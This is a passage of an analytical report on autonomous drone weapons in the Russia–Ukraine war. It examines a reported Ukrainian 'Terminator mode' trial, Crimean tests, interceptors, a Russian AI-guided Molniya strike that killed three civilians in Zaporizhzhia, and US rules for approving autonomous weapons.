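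False detections are much more serious when a drone does not wait for an operator. Suppose the software checks ten frames a second and wrongly detects a target in one frame out of 10,000. An operator who is watching can dismiss the error at a glance. A drone that searches alone for ten minutes checks 6,000 frames, so on average it finds six false targets in every ten flights. Developers can reduce this number by requiring the same match in many successive frames. This removes brief errors but not persistent ones, such as a tractor that looks like an armoured vehicle from every side.

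The boundary can also fail, because it is only as accurate as the drone's navigation. If jamming makes a drone misjudge its position by 300 metres, and the approved area is a square one kilometre across, at least 30% of the ground the drone searches will be outside the square.

### The trial near Chasiv Yar

New Scientist published the story on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The story's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a professional gamer and games entrepreneur who now owns a drone company. He spoke to the magazine at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

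In his account, ten quadcopters flew to the front in "Terminator mode", in which the software searched for targets and attacked them. The drones had no video feed or radio link. Operators later inspected the area with other drones and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and one truck, as UNITED24 Media quotes him. AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that his company has not repeated the trial.

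Kyiv has not confirmed Kokhanovskyy's account and is unlikely to, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). On 19 August 2026, UNITED24 Media called his statements the only evidence that fully autonomous weapons had killed soldiers. Five days later, Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) covered a strike on civilians. Kokhanovskyy's claim is technically modest, since a quadcopter with recognition software could plausibly have done this in 2024. But he supplies drones and would benefit from the publicity of being first.

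Other sources neither support nor refute Kokhanovskyy's account. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study of Ukrainian autonomy, told Nover that her contacts at the front thought real killer robots were far off (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). Their view is equally consistent with a small trial that few people heard about and with an exaggerated story. In April 2026, OECD's *Ukraine Plans AI-Driven Autonomous Combat Systems for Battlefield Use* classed the Ukrainian plans as a hazard and gave no indication that harm had already occurred, though by Kokhanovskyy's account such drones had killed people about two years earlier.

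The date is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal places the trial near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* also dates it to "about two years ago", near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, but says it happened during the Ukrainian counteroffensive, which took place in 2023. The two towns are close together, so the accounts agree on the location.

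The two accounts differ on when people gave up control. UNITED24 Media writes that the team programmed the drones before launch, with no human oversight. In craigssmith's version, the team launched the drones towards the battlefield and then switched them into autonomous mode. In that case, the operators could have checked where the drones were, and perhaps what was below them, until the switch. In both versions, nobody could stop an attack once the drones were in autonomous mode.

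Kokhanovskyy said that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead". The quotation refers to a bounded area but does not include its size or how long the drones would search it. "Everything" cannot be literally true, because a drone that attacked whatever it saw would also attack trees. The software must have had some list of target classes, and the reported hits suggest that it included people and trucks.

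Holding the trial at the front line was sensible in one respect, because few civilians stay between the two armies. But wounded soldiers, medics and soldiers trying to surrender can be there, and the law protects them. No published account describes software on these drones that could recognise such people. If 20 people were in the area, one of them a wounded soldier, and ten drones each hit a different person at random, the chance that the wounded soldier would be hit is one half.

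The results do not show that the software was good at finding targets either. If each of the three reported hits took one drone, the success rate was 30%, well below the CSIS estimates for guided drones whose targets a person had chosen. The other seven drones may have found nothing to attack, which would not count as failure. Judging the trial would require knowing how many soldiers and vehicles were in the area.

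### The tests in Crimea

President Zelensky dismissed Mykhailo Fedorov as defence minister in July 2026 (Farrell, 2026), and the New York Times published an interview with him on 31 July. According to *NYT* (2026), Meduza's digest of the newspaper's reporting, Fedorov described Ukrainian tests in Russian-annexed Crimea of AI systems that select targets independently. Meduza adds that nobody had reported deaths from these attacks by 24 August.

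| | Near Chasiv Yar, about 2024 | Crimea, described in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who described it | Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker | Fedorov, just out of office |
| Area | "This particular area", size not given | Crimea, no boundary given by Meduza |
| Allowed targets | "Everything it sees" | None listed by Meduza |
| Who could stop a drone | Nobody, once it was in autonomous mode | Not addressed by Meduza |
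| Reported harm | A couple of soldiers and one truck | No deaths reported by 24 August 2026 |

Fedorov was better placed to know, since he had run the ministry until that month, but he also had reason to promote the technology. In September he announced the Army of Robots, a defence technology initiative that aims to replace people on the battlefield.

The lack of reported deaths in Crimea is weak evidence that nobody died. Meduza calls the tests attacks, so the drones probably carried explosives and flew at real Russian targets. If the drones had no communications link, they sent back no pictures, and the Russian authorities may not have publicised any casualties.

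Crimea also differs from the ruins around Chasiv Yar in having towns, main roads and a large civilian population. Drones sent there are unlikely to hit Ukrainian troops but much more likely to come across civilian vehicles, so a great deal depends on the target classes. A drone that looks only for radars and air defence launchers is close to existing practice with autonomous weapons, while one that looks for trucks has a far wider envelope, even if its software is otherwise identical.

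### Interceptors and gun turrets

Objections to autonomy are weaker when the target has nobody on board. In June 2026 Fedorov, then still minister, announced that an interceptor drone had shot down a Shahed, a long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, over Kharkiv Oblast. According to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026), the interceptor automated 95% of the engagement, from launch to destruction. The operator clicks on a target and the drone flies towards it. As the drone gets close, its software recognises the Shahed and steers the drone into it.

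The 95% is a share of the process, not a hit rate, and the article does not explain how it was measured. The remaining 5% presumably includes the click that selects the target. Under the US definitions, this highly automated weapon would still be semi-autonomous.

Speed is a good reason to automate the flight but a weaker reason to remove the operator's approval click. Russia's newer jet-powered Geran-4 flies at 500 to 600 km/h, so it travels about 300 metres during a two-second click. The delay is a bigger problem when one operator must approve many targets. Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 interceptors that requires a person only at the last step, and Small Wars Journal adds that this is "for now". If one operator spends ten seconds on each of 64 targets, the last approval comes almost 11 minutes after the first, and a drone at 550 km/h covers nearly 100 km in that time. More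 operators would shorten the queue, but it would be cheaper to let one click approve a whole group. The operator would then be approving whatever the software had put in the group.

Turrets are more closely linked to attacks on people. *War's next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026) describes machine guns on ground robots that Ukrainian units began fielding in 2024. An operator, sometimes in a dugout hundreds of metres away, aims with day and thermal cameras and fires from a tablet. The turrets can shoot at low-flying drones. A gunner has only seconds to react to a small attack drone, so a unit would have good reason to want the gun to fire at drones by itself. The same gun and cameras also work against infantry, and extending automatic fire to people could require only a software change. Fedorov has said that sensors, drones and machine guns on automated turrets could replace much of the infantry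 now at the front, according to NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*.

The first trial against ground targets took place about two years before the Kharkiv interception, so interceptors cannot have led to it. Interceptor software also does not carry over easily to ground targets, because recognising a Shahed against the sky is much simpler than recognising an army truck among civilian vans. Users may also add human control as targets get harder, as the US Navy did when it extended the Phalanx to small boats.

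Habits may carry over from air defence to ground attack. The same companies, officials and operators deal with both kinds of weapon, and Kokhanovskyy has moved from ground attack to air defence. After a year of approving machine-selected targets that are nearly always Shaheds, an operator may be quick to approve a machine-selected truck. There is no public evidence yet that this has happened. A unit could make it less likely by keeping the target classes of its turrets and interceptors separate, so that adding people as a target class requires a new decision.

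### Who approves

No published account of the 2024 trial appears to name the unit that launched the drones or the officer who allowed it. The defence ministry's current rules ban fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages of interception, according to UNITED24 Media. Small Wars Journal describes a stricter rule that bars AI from the final stage. Such a rule seems unlikely, because it would outlaw the terminal guidance that the ministry recommends for purchase.

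UNITED24 Media also writes that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Both statements can be true if the ministry has a general prohibition but no procedure for trials and exceptions. In that case, either the Crimea tests broke the rule or someone decided it did not apply to them. It is unclear whether the prohibition existed in 2024.

Ukrainian doctrine already allowed for autonomy by then. The Ukrainian edition of Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025), a guide to humanitarian law, cites a doctrine dated 1 January 2024. The doctrine defines an unmanned system as one that can carry out its tasks autonomously, by remote control or according to a set plan. The guide's own definition of an autonomous unmanned system is close to the American one but adds that the system acts within mission parameters people set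 beforehand.

Brave1, which the government launched in April 2023, connects the developers with the state. The ministries of defence and digital transformation lead it, with support from the National Security and Defense Council, according to Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine*. It helps start-ups with funding, certification and procurement. The interceptor's maker, which takes part in Brave1, went from a prototype to a successful combat trial in less than a year.

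*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, gives the most detailed account of official testing. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it while the pilot kept his hands off the controls. To pass, a company had to hit the vehicle twice in no more than three attempts. Six of the seven companies passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase. It called this the first large-scale test with one scenario and clear criteria, although it also reported that units were already using more than 70 AI-powered systems.

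Testing in a common scenario was better than relying on manufacturers' own figures, but the pass mark was low. A module that hits half the time would pass half the time, and one that hits 80% of the time would pass 90% of the time. The ministry describes a single type of target and mentions no civilian vehicles. The test therefore measured how well each drone follows a vehicle, and a company could pass with software that cannot tell an army truck from a bus. This is reasonable when a pilot chooses the target, but it would not be enough for the drones in the Crimea tests.

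The ministry does not mention what happens when a manufacturer changes its software after passing. Changes are likely to be frequent. UNN's *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed training AI for drones on combat data* reports that the government has allowed developers to train drone AI on combat data. The law firm Asters explains that companies may be able to train and test models on relevant data without direct access to sensitive databases. They could then also use that data for reverification (testing again after a change), if anyone requires it.

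Euromaidan Press reports that each version of the interceptor was accepted or rejected based on frontline use rather than peacetime test cycles. This makes some sense for an interceptor, because if an update makes the software worse, the Shahed flies on and everyone can see the failure. With a ground-attack drone that has no communications link, a failure may go unnoticed, because the drone can destroy the wrong truck and appear to the unit that launched it to have succeeded.

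It is less clear what brigades may decide for themselves. The official code for large-scale procurement does not by itself determine which mode a crew may use on a given day or whether a brigade needs permission to install an update. Small Wars Journal warns that American commanders might come to treat removing people from the decision as a practical necessity, without waiting for approval from above. The temptation is probably greater for Ukrainian commanders who are already short of soldiers.

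### The argument from survival

Fedorov argues that robots should do the fighting whenever possible because "that is how we save the lives of our soldiers". He told the New York Times that drones account for about 95% of Russian losses along the front. He says the next stage is systems that attack independently. Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov* reported that the ministry ultimately wanted machine vision and AI on "100%" of frontline drones. According to RazomUA, Fedorov has also called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and said they will protect the countries that have them.

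Ukraine has good reasons to test drones that choose their own targets. It is fighting a larger country that is working on the same technology, jamming regularly cuts its pilots' links to their drones, and each piloted drone takes up a trained soldier. If Ukraine alone kept people in every decision, it might lose soldiers and ground it could have saved. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible", and that international law will always clash with this to some extent.

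Most of the lives that Fedorov wants to save do not depend on machines choosing targets. A soldier who operates a turret from a dugout is safer than one behind the gun, whether a person or a machine picks the target. According to AP, President Zelensky said that one successful attack this year involved no human soldiers. Remote control would be enough for such an attack. The argument that autonomous target selection saves lives therefore depends on what it adds to remote control and terminal guidance. It could let one person launch many drones at once, or let drones reach places where no control link works. Those gains are plausible and might be large, but the only trial with published results, which had perhaps three hits from ten drones, is not evidence of them.

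The nuclear comparison is also doubtful. Nuclear weapons protect their owners mainly because nobody uses them, whereas autonomous drones are useful only if armies launch them. Any advantage from the drones may also be brief, because they are cheap enough for Russia to copy quickly. According to Small Wars Journal, the first state to make such strikes routine will probably put pressure on the rest, including those that would rather keep people involved in decisions to strike.

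Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists weighing expected harm to civilians among the decisions for which armed forces are adopting AI. Software that scores trucks does not weigh that harm. The commander would have to do so before launch, for everything the drone might find, and could not revise the judgement if a bus arrived. After a mistake, there might be no video or operator's log to show what happened. Small Wars Journal argues that this would make violations harder to prove and easier to deny.

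Hoskins also has little faith in keeping a human in the loop. He calls it a "nonsensical argument" because the AI's speed and authority push operators to agree with it, and even when they disagree and are right, their objection changes nothing. Operators do face that pressure, but in 2003 one Patriot crew doubted its computer and held its fire on a friendly jet. How often a person makes that difference depends on how much time and information they have, and Ukraine's rule is worth keeping only if operators get enough of both.

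Ukrainian officials are divided. Fedorov's strategy caused a conflict within the military command, according to RazomUA. Tsvok, an official whose department works on battlefield AI, told AP that the aim was "not about reaching 100% autonomy" but about efficiency. In October 2026 NPR reported Zelensky's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year. Ukraine also warned in a submission to the United Nations that hastily adding AI with flawed target identification to weapons could increase civilian casualties.

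## Russian drones and the Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026

Russia has also been handing more of the attack to software. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone crashed in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that people had sent it to a filling station and let its software choose the target there. The case is better documented than either of Ukraine's own trials, although nearly all the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials.

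### The Lancet, the V2U and the Shahed

The Lancet is a Russian drone that circles over the front before it dives on a target. Its operator chooses the target from the drone's video and at first also steered the dive. In videos that Russian channels published from late 2023, a box closes around a vehicle and a message appears indicating a lock. This tracking widened the conditions in which a Lancet could attack, since the drone no longer needed a clean signal over the last stretch. The Russian footage is good evidence of the tracking, but because the channels mostly publish hits, it doesn't show how often the lock fails. It also doesn't show whether the operator or the software first put the box there.

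The V2U, a strike drone that appeared in 2025, may have been able to search for its own targets. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister and writes under the name "Flash", said that V2U wrecks had a camera and a computer but no control antenna, the same as he later found on another drone. RBC-Ukraine reported that he also said Russian developers were using the V2U to train a neural network. dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia* lists it among drones whose tests exclude people from the decision. If that is right, the human role had shrunk to what people do before launch. The evidence is moderate, because a wreck shows what equipment a drone carried but seldom what its software did.

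Shaheds have flown without a pilot for much longer, but the ordinary version only flies to coordinates that its crew enter before launch, so it suits stationary targets. Ukraine reportedly shot down a newer version with a camera and a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for robots and image recognition. UNITED24 Media reported that analysts compared the system to a missile's seeker that can guide the drone onto a target without satellite navigation. This widened the conditions in which the drone can be used, and could also widen its class of target from fixed points to objects that a camera can follow.

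A Ukrainian major general, Vladyslav Klochkov, went further and claimed that a drone marked MS001 could analyse targets and strike without any outside input. TechStory, one of the outlets that reported the claim in English, gives no further evidence for it. There is much stronger evidence for the Shahed's computer, which could steer a drone onto a preset target or search for a new one.

### Trials of the Molniya from May to July 2026

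The Molniya ("lightning") is one of Russia's cheapest strike drones, a small aeroplane made of plywood, aluminium tubes and foam. According to 24 Канал, it carries up to 5 kg of explosive for 30 to 60 km, depending on the version. The ordinary Molniya needs a pilot and a radio link. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes a variant with only a camera and an onboard computer, which navigates, searches for a target and attacks by itself.

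Ukraine says Russia began testing this variant over Zaporizhzhia in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that these tests followed months of other self-targeting trials. Ukrainian crews first shot down some of the new Molniyas in late June, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026).

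On 1 July Beskrestnov reported that a Molniya without a control antenna had attacked a Ukrainian site, and called this a bad sign. On 3 July he wrote that Russia had begun using the autonomous version on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia, and warned residents that drone detectors, which pick up radio signals, would no longer protect them. The fatal strike came on 6 July.

"Mass scale" here meant up to ten launches a day, according to sUAS News. Euromaidan Press gave the same figure for Molniyas of every kind in that sector. Even so, the drones had gone from first test flights to daily attacks in about two months.

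Local air defence officials said that Russia was testing the drones on fuel pumps and propane tanks at filling stations and on military recruitment centres, according to the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Nobody has established why Russia chose these targets. Propane tanks would be convenient for testing because they are large, stationary and look much the same at every station.

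Russian forces were also attacking filling stations with drones steered by people. On 2 July a fibre-optic drone hit one in Kharkiv and injured three people, including a seven-year-old, according to Gwara Media (2026). So the decision to attack filling stations was not limited to autonomous drones, and having a pilot with a reliable link did not prevent harm to a child.

### The crash on 6 July

The drone that killed the three civilians was one of about six flying as a group, and Ukrainian air defence officials detected no radio signals from any of them. The drones may have flown independently after leaving together on similar routes. Drones can also stay together without radio by watching one another through their cameras, but the published accounts of the strike don't mention this. One of the drones failed to clear an apartment building on its way to the filling station, hit a wall and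 exploded near people sheltering below.

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. On the evening of the strike, the emergency service counted two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavnoe.

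Accounts from the day differ from the later reconstruction. The regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, said the drone hit the grounds of the station and damaged cars there. If he was right, it reached the place its programmers had chosen, and the software may have had a chance to pick an object. If the drone hit a building on the way, the software may never have had that chance. Both accounts could be true of the attack as a whole, because fragments from the wall could have reached the cars, or another drone in the group could have hit the station. For the fatal drone, the later account is more likely to be right because it draws on a forensic examination, while the governor was speaking within hours of the strike.

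The time of day is also uncertain. The emergency service described a morning attack, whereas prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* placed it in the afternoon. UNN reported that Russian forces had been attacking the city's filling stations since the morning and had injured three people in one strike. This may be an early report of the same strike.

### Who chose the target

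According to investigators, people programmed the drone to fly to a particular filling station. They also loaded images of the terrain so that the computer could compare them with the camera's view and stay on course without satellite navigation. Near the station, software trained to recognise certain types of object was to take over, find one and steer into it. Officials think the intended target was most likely a propane tank. They inferred this from the types of target in the code, but could not confirm it because the drone crashed before reaching its target.

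Some retellings misreport this division of labour. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". According to the reconstruction, people selected the station and the drone never reached it.

Such a drone may not count as an autonomous weapon system under the US definition. The Pentagon treats lock-on-after-launch missiles as semi-autonomous if the seeker is likely to detect only the chosen targets. A Molniya that began its search directly above one filling station, and found only that station's fuel tanks, might pass this test. Its designers could then argue that people chose the target and the software chose only the point of impact, much as an anti-tank missile may aim for the turret.

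The defence depends on accurate navigation and on when the search begins. If the software started looking a kilometre early, or the drone drifted off course, the software could find a tank at another station or behind a block of flats, and nothing in the published descriptions suggests that it could tell that tank from the approved one. The drone would then have selected a target that nobody had approved. No published account gives the distance at which the recognition software switched on.

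The people who programmed the flight also couldn't know who would be standing beside the tank when the drone arrived. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". His description fits the evidence better than the idea of a machine that decides whom to kill, and it leaves responsibility with whoever chose the station and the list of objects.

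### What failed

Navigation is the most likely technical failure. The computer could use the stored images to locate the drone, but a picture taken from above does not directly show a building's height. A winged drone also can't hover. At an assumed 100 km/h, banked at 45 degrees, its turning radius is about 80 metres, so it would have to detect a wide wall in its path nearly three seconds ahead. A pilot with live video would have seen the building too, though pilots also crash.

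The recognition software may have contributed. If it had already locked on to an object, it might have steered the drone straight at that object and too low to pass the building. It could also have mistaken something on or near the wall for a tank. The drone's computer might have contained data showing what happened, if it survived the explosion, but investigators have not published a record of the drone's last seconds, so nobody outside the investigation can say whether the software was still following its route or had begun to attack.

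Whichever part failed, Russia tested the system over a city, so a crash was likely to be near people. Kramer's sources described the system as experimental, and experimental aircraft crash often. On a test range, the same fault would have cost Russia only a cheap drone and a computer worth a few hundred dollars.

The strike could have done more harm if the drone had worked as its designers intended. It would have detonated its explosive, possibly 5 kg, against a propane tank while there were cars on the forecourt. Better software would have made that outcome more likely. The planners' gravest error was to target a filling station in a city, and they would have made the same error with any weapon.

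Some experts argue that all weapons should carry AI, because software can check what it is about to hit and an ordinary bomb or shell cannot. A drone that can recognise its target should land closer to it than one that only flies to coordinates, which in a city could spare a block of flats. But the check helps only if the software can also call off the attack. Investigators described types of object the drone was to hit, and no published account mentions anything, such as a person near the tank, that would have made it break off.

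### Flying without a radio link

Russia had good military reasons to remove the antenna. Without it, jammers had no link to cut and detectors had no signal to pick up. The drone also didn't need a pilot, and drone pilots have become prime targets in the war. According to Euromaidan Press, the aircraft reflects little radar and gives off little heat, so defenders may not notice it until it is almost overhead.

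The same change meant that nobody could stop the attack. A Ukrainian drone that locks on 500 metres from its target flies by itself for about 18 seconds. A Molniya without an antenna flies by itself from launch. At 100 km/h it takes 18 minutes to reach a target 30 km away, and nobody can recall it during the flight, which is long enough for a queue of cars to form at a filling station.

Residents near the front also lost a warning to take cover, because their detectors could not pick up the new Molniyas. Ukrainian crews can still shoot the drones down with interceptors, and two interceptor models from General Cherry accounted for 43% of the Molniyas Ukraine brought down in March 2026. But crews have to spot the drones first, and drones shot down over a city still fall inside it.

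Russia had less drastic ways to get past the jammers. Beskrestnov said Russia was already testing a fibre-optic Molniya, which would emit no radio signal and leave a pilot in control until impact.

A cheaper option would have been a receiver that only listened for an order to abort. Such a receiver emits almost nothing, so it would not make the drone easier to detect. If a jammer blocked the order, the drone would carry on, as it does now. The designers may have feared that Ukraine would discover the order and send it to every Molniya, although encryption could largely prevent that. Or they may have seen no need for the receiver.

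### How strong the forensic evidence is

Each of the five main findings is compatible with more than one kind of drone, so the table compares what investigators would expect to find for three kinds. The entries are judgements about typical designs.

| Finding | Pilot steers, software finishes the attack | Drone flies to preset coordinates | Software picks the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No antenna | Unlikely, unless it trails a cable | Expected | Expected |
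| No radio signals from the group | Unlikely, unless they trail cables | Expected | Expected |
| Jetson computer | Expected | Possible, for navigation by images | Expected |
| Stored terrain images | Possible | Possible | Expected |
| Code with types of target | Possible | Unlikely | Expected |

The missing antenna suggests that no pilot was flying the drone, and the code suggests that it did more than fly to set coordinates. Together they are strong evidence that the software was meant to choose what to hit. The Nvidia module proves rather little on its own, although Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the New York Times that it "is the best proof" of Russian experiments with autonomous AI. Ukrainian military intelligence found the same module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, in August 2026, and the one in the Shahed may only steer the drone onto a target its crew had set.

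The case therefore depends mostly on the code, which is the evidence outsiders can check least. Ukrainian officials said they could read it because the module was not encrypted. They showed New York Times reporters two drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia computers inside. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins, which it does not sell in Russia but which resellers offer widely. But the accounts of what the code contained come only from the officials.

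It is also unclear whether the evidence from those two drones applies to the one that killed people. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the New York Times article. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian summary of the same article, says that Ukraine analysed chips from drones that had not exploded. Tom's Hardware writes that investigators recovered unencrypted modules from both the fatal attack and intact drones. Kramer's own wording, "the Nvidia chip in the Zaporizhzhia attack", fits the Tom's Hardware account better, but the group had about six drones, so the chip could have come from one other than the fatal drone.

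Ukraine also has an interest in the story, because it wants allies to see Russia as reckless and to tighten controls on electronics exports. But Beskrestnov published his warnings on 1 and 3 July, so Ukrainian officials did not invent the autonomous Molniya after the strike to explain three deaths. He had also asked people to report similar finds to him or to commanders, as someone trying to understand a new weapon would.

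Beskrestnov said an intercepted Molniya had a separate circuit to blow it up if anyone opened the top cover, yet the officials found the data inside unprotected. The designers may have relied on the explosive instead of encrypting the data, which would be careless but not unusual in a cheap drone still under test.

Russia was very likely testing drones of this kind over Zaporizhzhia, and one of them likely killed the three civilians. It is unknown whether the drone's software had started to choose a target when it hit the wall. Bondar made the suitably narrow claim that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system causing civilian deaths.

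### Russian approval and testing

No published account names the Russian officer who allowed the trials, and the Russian authorities have not publicly acknowledged the strike, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. Preliminary Ukrainian assessments point to the 50th "Varyag" Unmanned Systems Brigade as the main operator. It works in the area alongside Rubicon, another unit that tests new drones. The units' role suggests that someone senior wanted the trials, since armies usually choose deliberately to give new weapons to specialist units, but it doesn't show what rules, if any, the units had to follow.

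Russian media treated the drone as good news. On 1 July Lenta.ru, citing Beskrestnov, reported that it had attacked without a pilot. Life.ru, which receives money from Russia's digital ministry, presented his warning as evidence that the defence industry was making drones more effective and harder to jam. Rostec, the state arms corporation, had shown the Molniya to foreign buyers at an exhibition in Belarus in June, although Euromaidan Press does not say whether Rostec offered the autonomous version.

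If Kushnikov is right, developers first trained the software in virtual reality, where they could easily generate thousands of views of a propane tank. Units then seem to have tested it on real filling stations. A simulation may leave out glare, smoke or a building in the way, and engineers would normally look for such problems on a test range before flying near people. Russia may have done so in unreported trials.

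An attack also makes a poor test when the drone has no antenna, because the drone sends back no video or measurements to show developers what the software recognised or why it crashed. They may learn from a reconnaissance drone or Ukrainian news reports that something exploded near a filling station. Ukrainian investigators have the computers that held the record, and they probably know more about some of these test flights than the people who launched them. Three days after the fatal crash, another Russian attack on a filling station in Zaporizhzhia killed one person and injured three, according to the Ukrainian outlet DSnews. DSnews does not identify the type of drone, but the earlier deaths had not made Russian commanders stop attacking such places.

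In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has accepted the principle of human control but insists that each state should decide what form that control takes. In a paper submitted in 2019, it said that a human operator or a higher-level control system should be able to change a weapon's mode or switch it off. Russia also says that existing humanitarian law is enough, and it voted against the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024.

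The Molniya without an antenna is hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper because nobody can switch it off after launch. Russia could answer that people controlled it beforehand by choosing the route, the station and the types of object. That answer has some force, since armies say much the same about artillery shells. But if choices before launch are enough, almost every weapon that a person launches is under human control, and the principle rules out very little.

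McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that the technology may outpace both countries' frameworks for human control, and that battlefield incentives will override human judgements about proportionate force and civilian harm. She expects hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could be operating on one battlefield within a few years. The Zaporizhzhia trials suggest that these incentives are already overriding human judgement in Russia. Ukraine has also tested such drones, but it at least has a published ban on fully autonomous operation that critics can hold it to.

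## Who must approve a wider envelope

Nobody has publicly named the Russian officer who allowed the Molniya flights over Zaporizhzhia. The United States, by contrast, publishes its approval rules, in the 2023 directive that also defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An outsider can use them to work out which officials would have to approve a wider envelope for an American weapon, and when no senior official's approval would be needed.

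The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that the directive does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports. The directive requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. A commander can exercise that judgement by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, without controlling each shot. Because the standard is so flexible, the limits on a particular weapon depend largely on who must approve it and what they check.

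### Which weapons need senior review

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, the stage when its makers have matured the technology and begin to engineer the weapon itself. They are the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer. The same officials must approve the weapon again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

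Before development, the officials verify that the plan for the weapon accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. Before fielding, they verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use rather than for tests, exercises or experiments. An American version of the ten-drone trial near Chasiv Yar would probably have counted as fielding, because the drones targeted real soldiers.

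Many weapons are exempt from these approvals. The examples in the table are judgements about how the Department of Defense would classify each weapon.

| Exempt weapon | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | It has no mode that its users intend to be autonomous | A drone that steers itself to a target a person chose |
| Operator-supervised defence of bases, or of ships, vehicles and aircraft with people aboard | It fires only at equipment, to stop attacks that leave little time or come in large numbers | Phalanx, Patriot |
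| Operator-supervised defence of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels | It fires only at equipment | A gun that protects an uncrewed boat |
| Non-lethal weapon that uses no physical impact | It acts only on equipment | A jammer |

Phalanx and Patriot have both killed people on their own side, and neither would need senior review today. The exemption makes sense because these weapons protect people from attacks that are often too fast for a person to handle, and an operator can stop the weapons. But limiting the exemption to equipment targets would not have protected the airmen Patriot killed in 2003, because a crewed jet presumably counts as equipment.

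The exemption also depends on a weapon's design. A weapon counts as operator-supervised if its operators could in principle stop it in time, even if some crews, such as the poorly trained ones Hawley described, could not. The services must certify that operators have the necessary training, but no senior reviewer checks this for exempt weapons.

The wording on protecting drones is looser than the wording on protecting bases because it does not require that the attack leave little time to respond or come in large numbers. Any air defence vehicle within range might endanger a drone deep in enemy territory, so a supervised weapon that destroyed those vehicles could arguably count as defending the drone, even though the mission as a whole was an attack.

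The service that wants the weapon decides whether it is exempt. Pentagon guidance is supposed to require a record of that decision before development and again before fielding. A working group of officials from the main Pentagon offices advises the service on request.

### When a modified weapon needs a new review

Senior approval covers a particular scope. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside that scope.

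These triggers cover the class of target, place (through operating environments) and countermeasures such as jamming, but they omit duration and the human role. If users extend a drone's search from ten minutes to two hours, they need a new review only if officials treat the longer search as a new mission or environment. A longer duration can matter a great deal, as it did at Dhahran in 1991, when a software error that grew with running time let a Scud through. A change in the human role that turns a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one needs review under a separate rule.

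The directive guards against autonomy creep in one respect by requiring officials to compare a new version with the one they approved, not with its immediate predecessor. Suppose they approved a drone for five types of military vehicle, and each of five updates adds one more. No update lengthens the list by more than a fifth, but the last version has twice as many types as the officials approved. The safeguard works only if someone keeps the original approval and checks each update against it. The directive also doesn't define "substantially", so two careful officials could disagree about which updates need review.

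Weapons exempt from senior review have no senior approval against which to compare later changes. In the worked example of the base-defence gun, six additions raised the number of combinations of conditions from 2 to 48. If an American service owned the gun and an operator supervised it, the service could make all six additions without senior review.

### Three widenings and the flow chart

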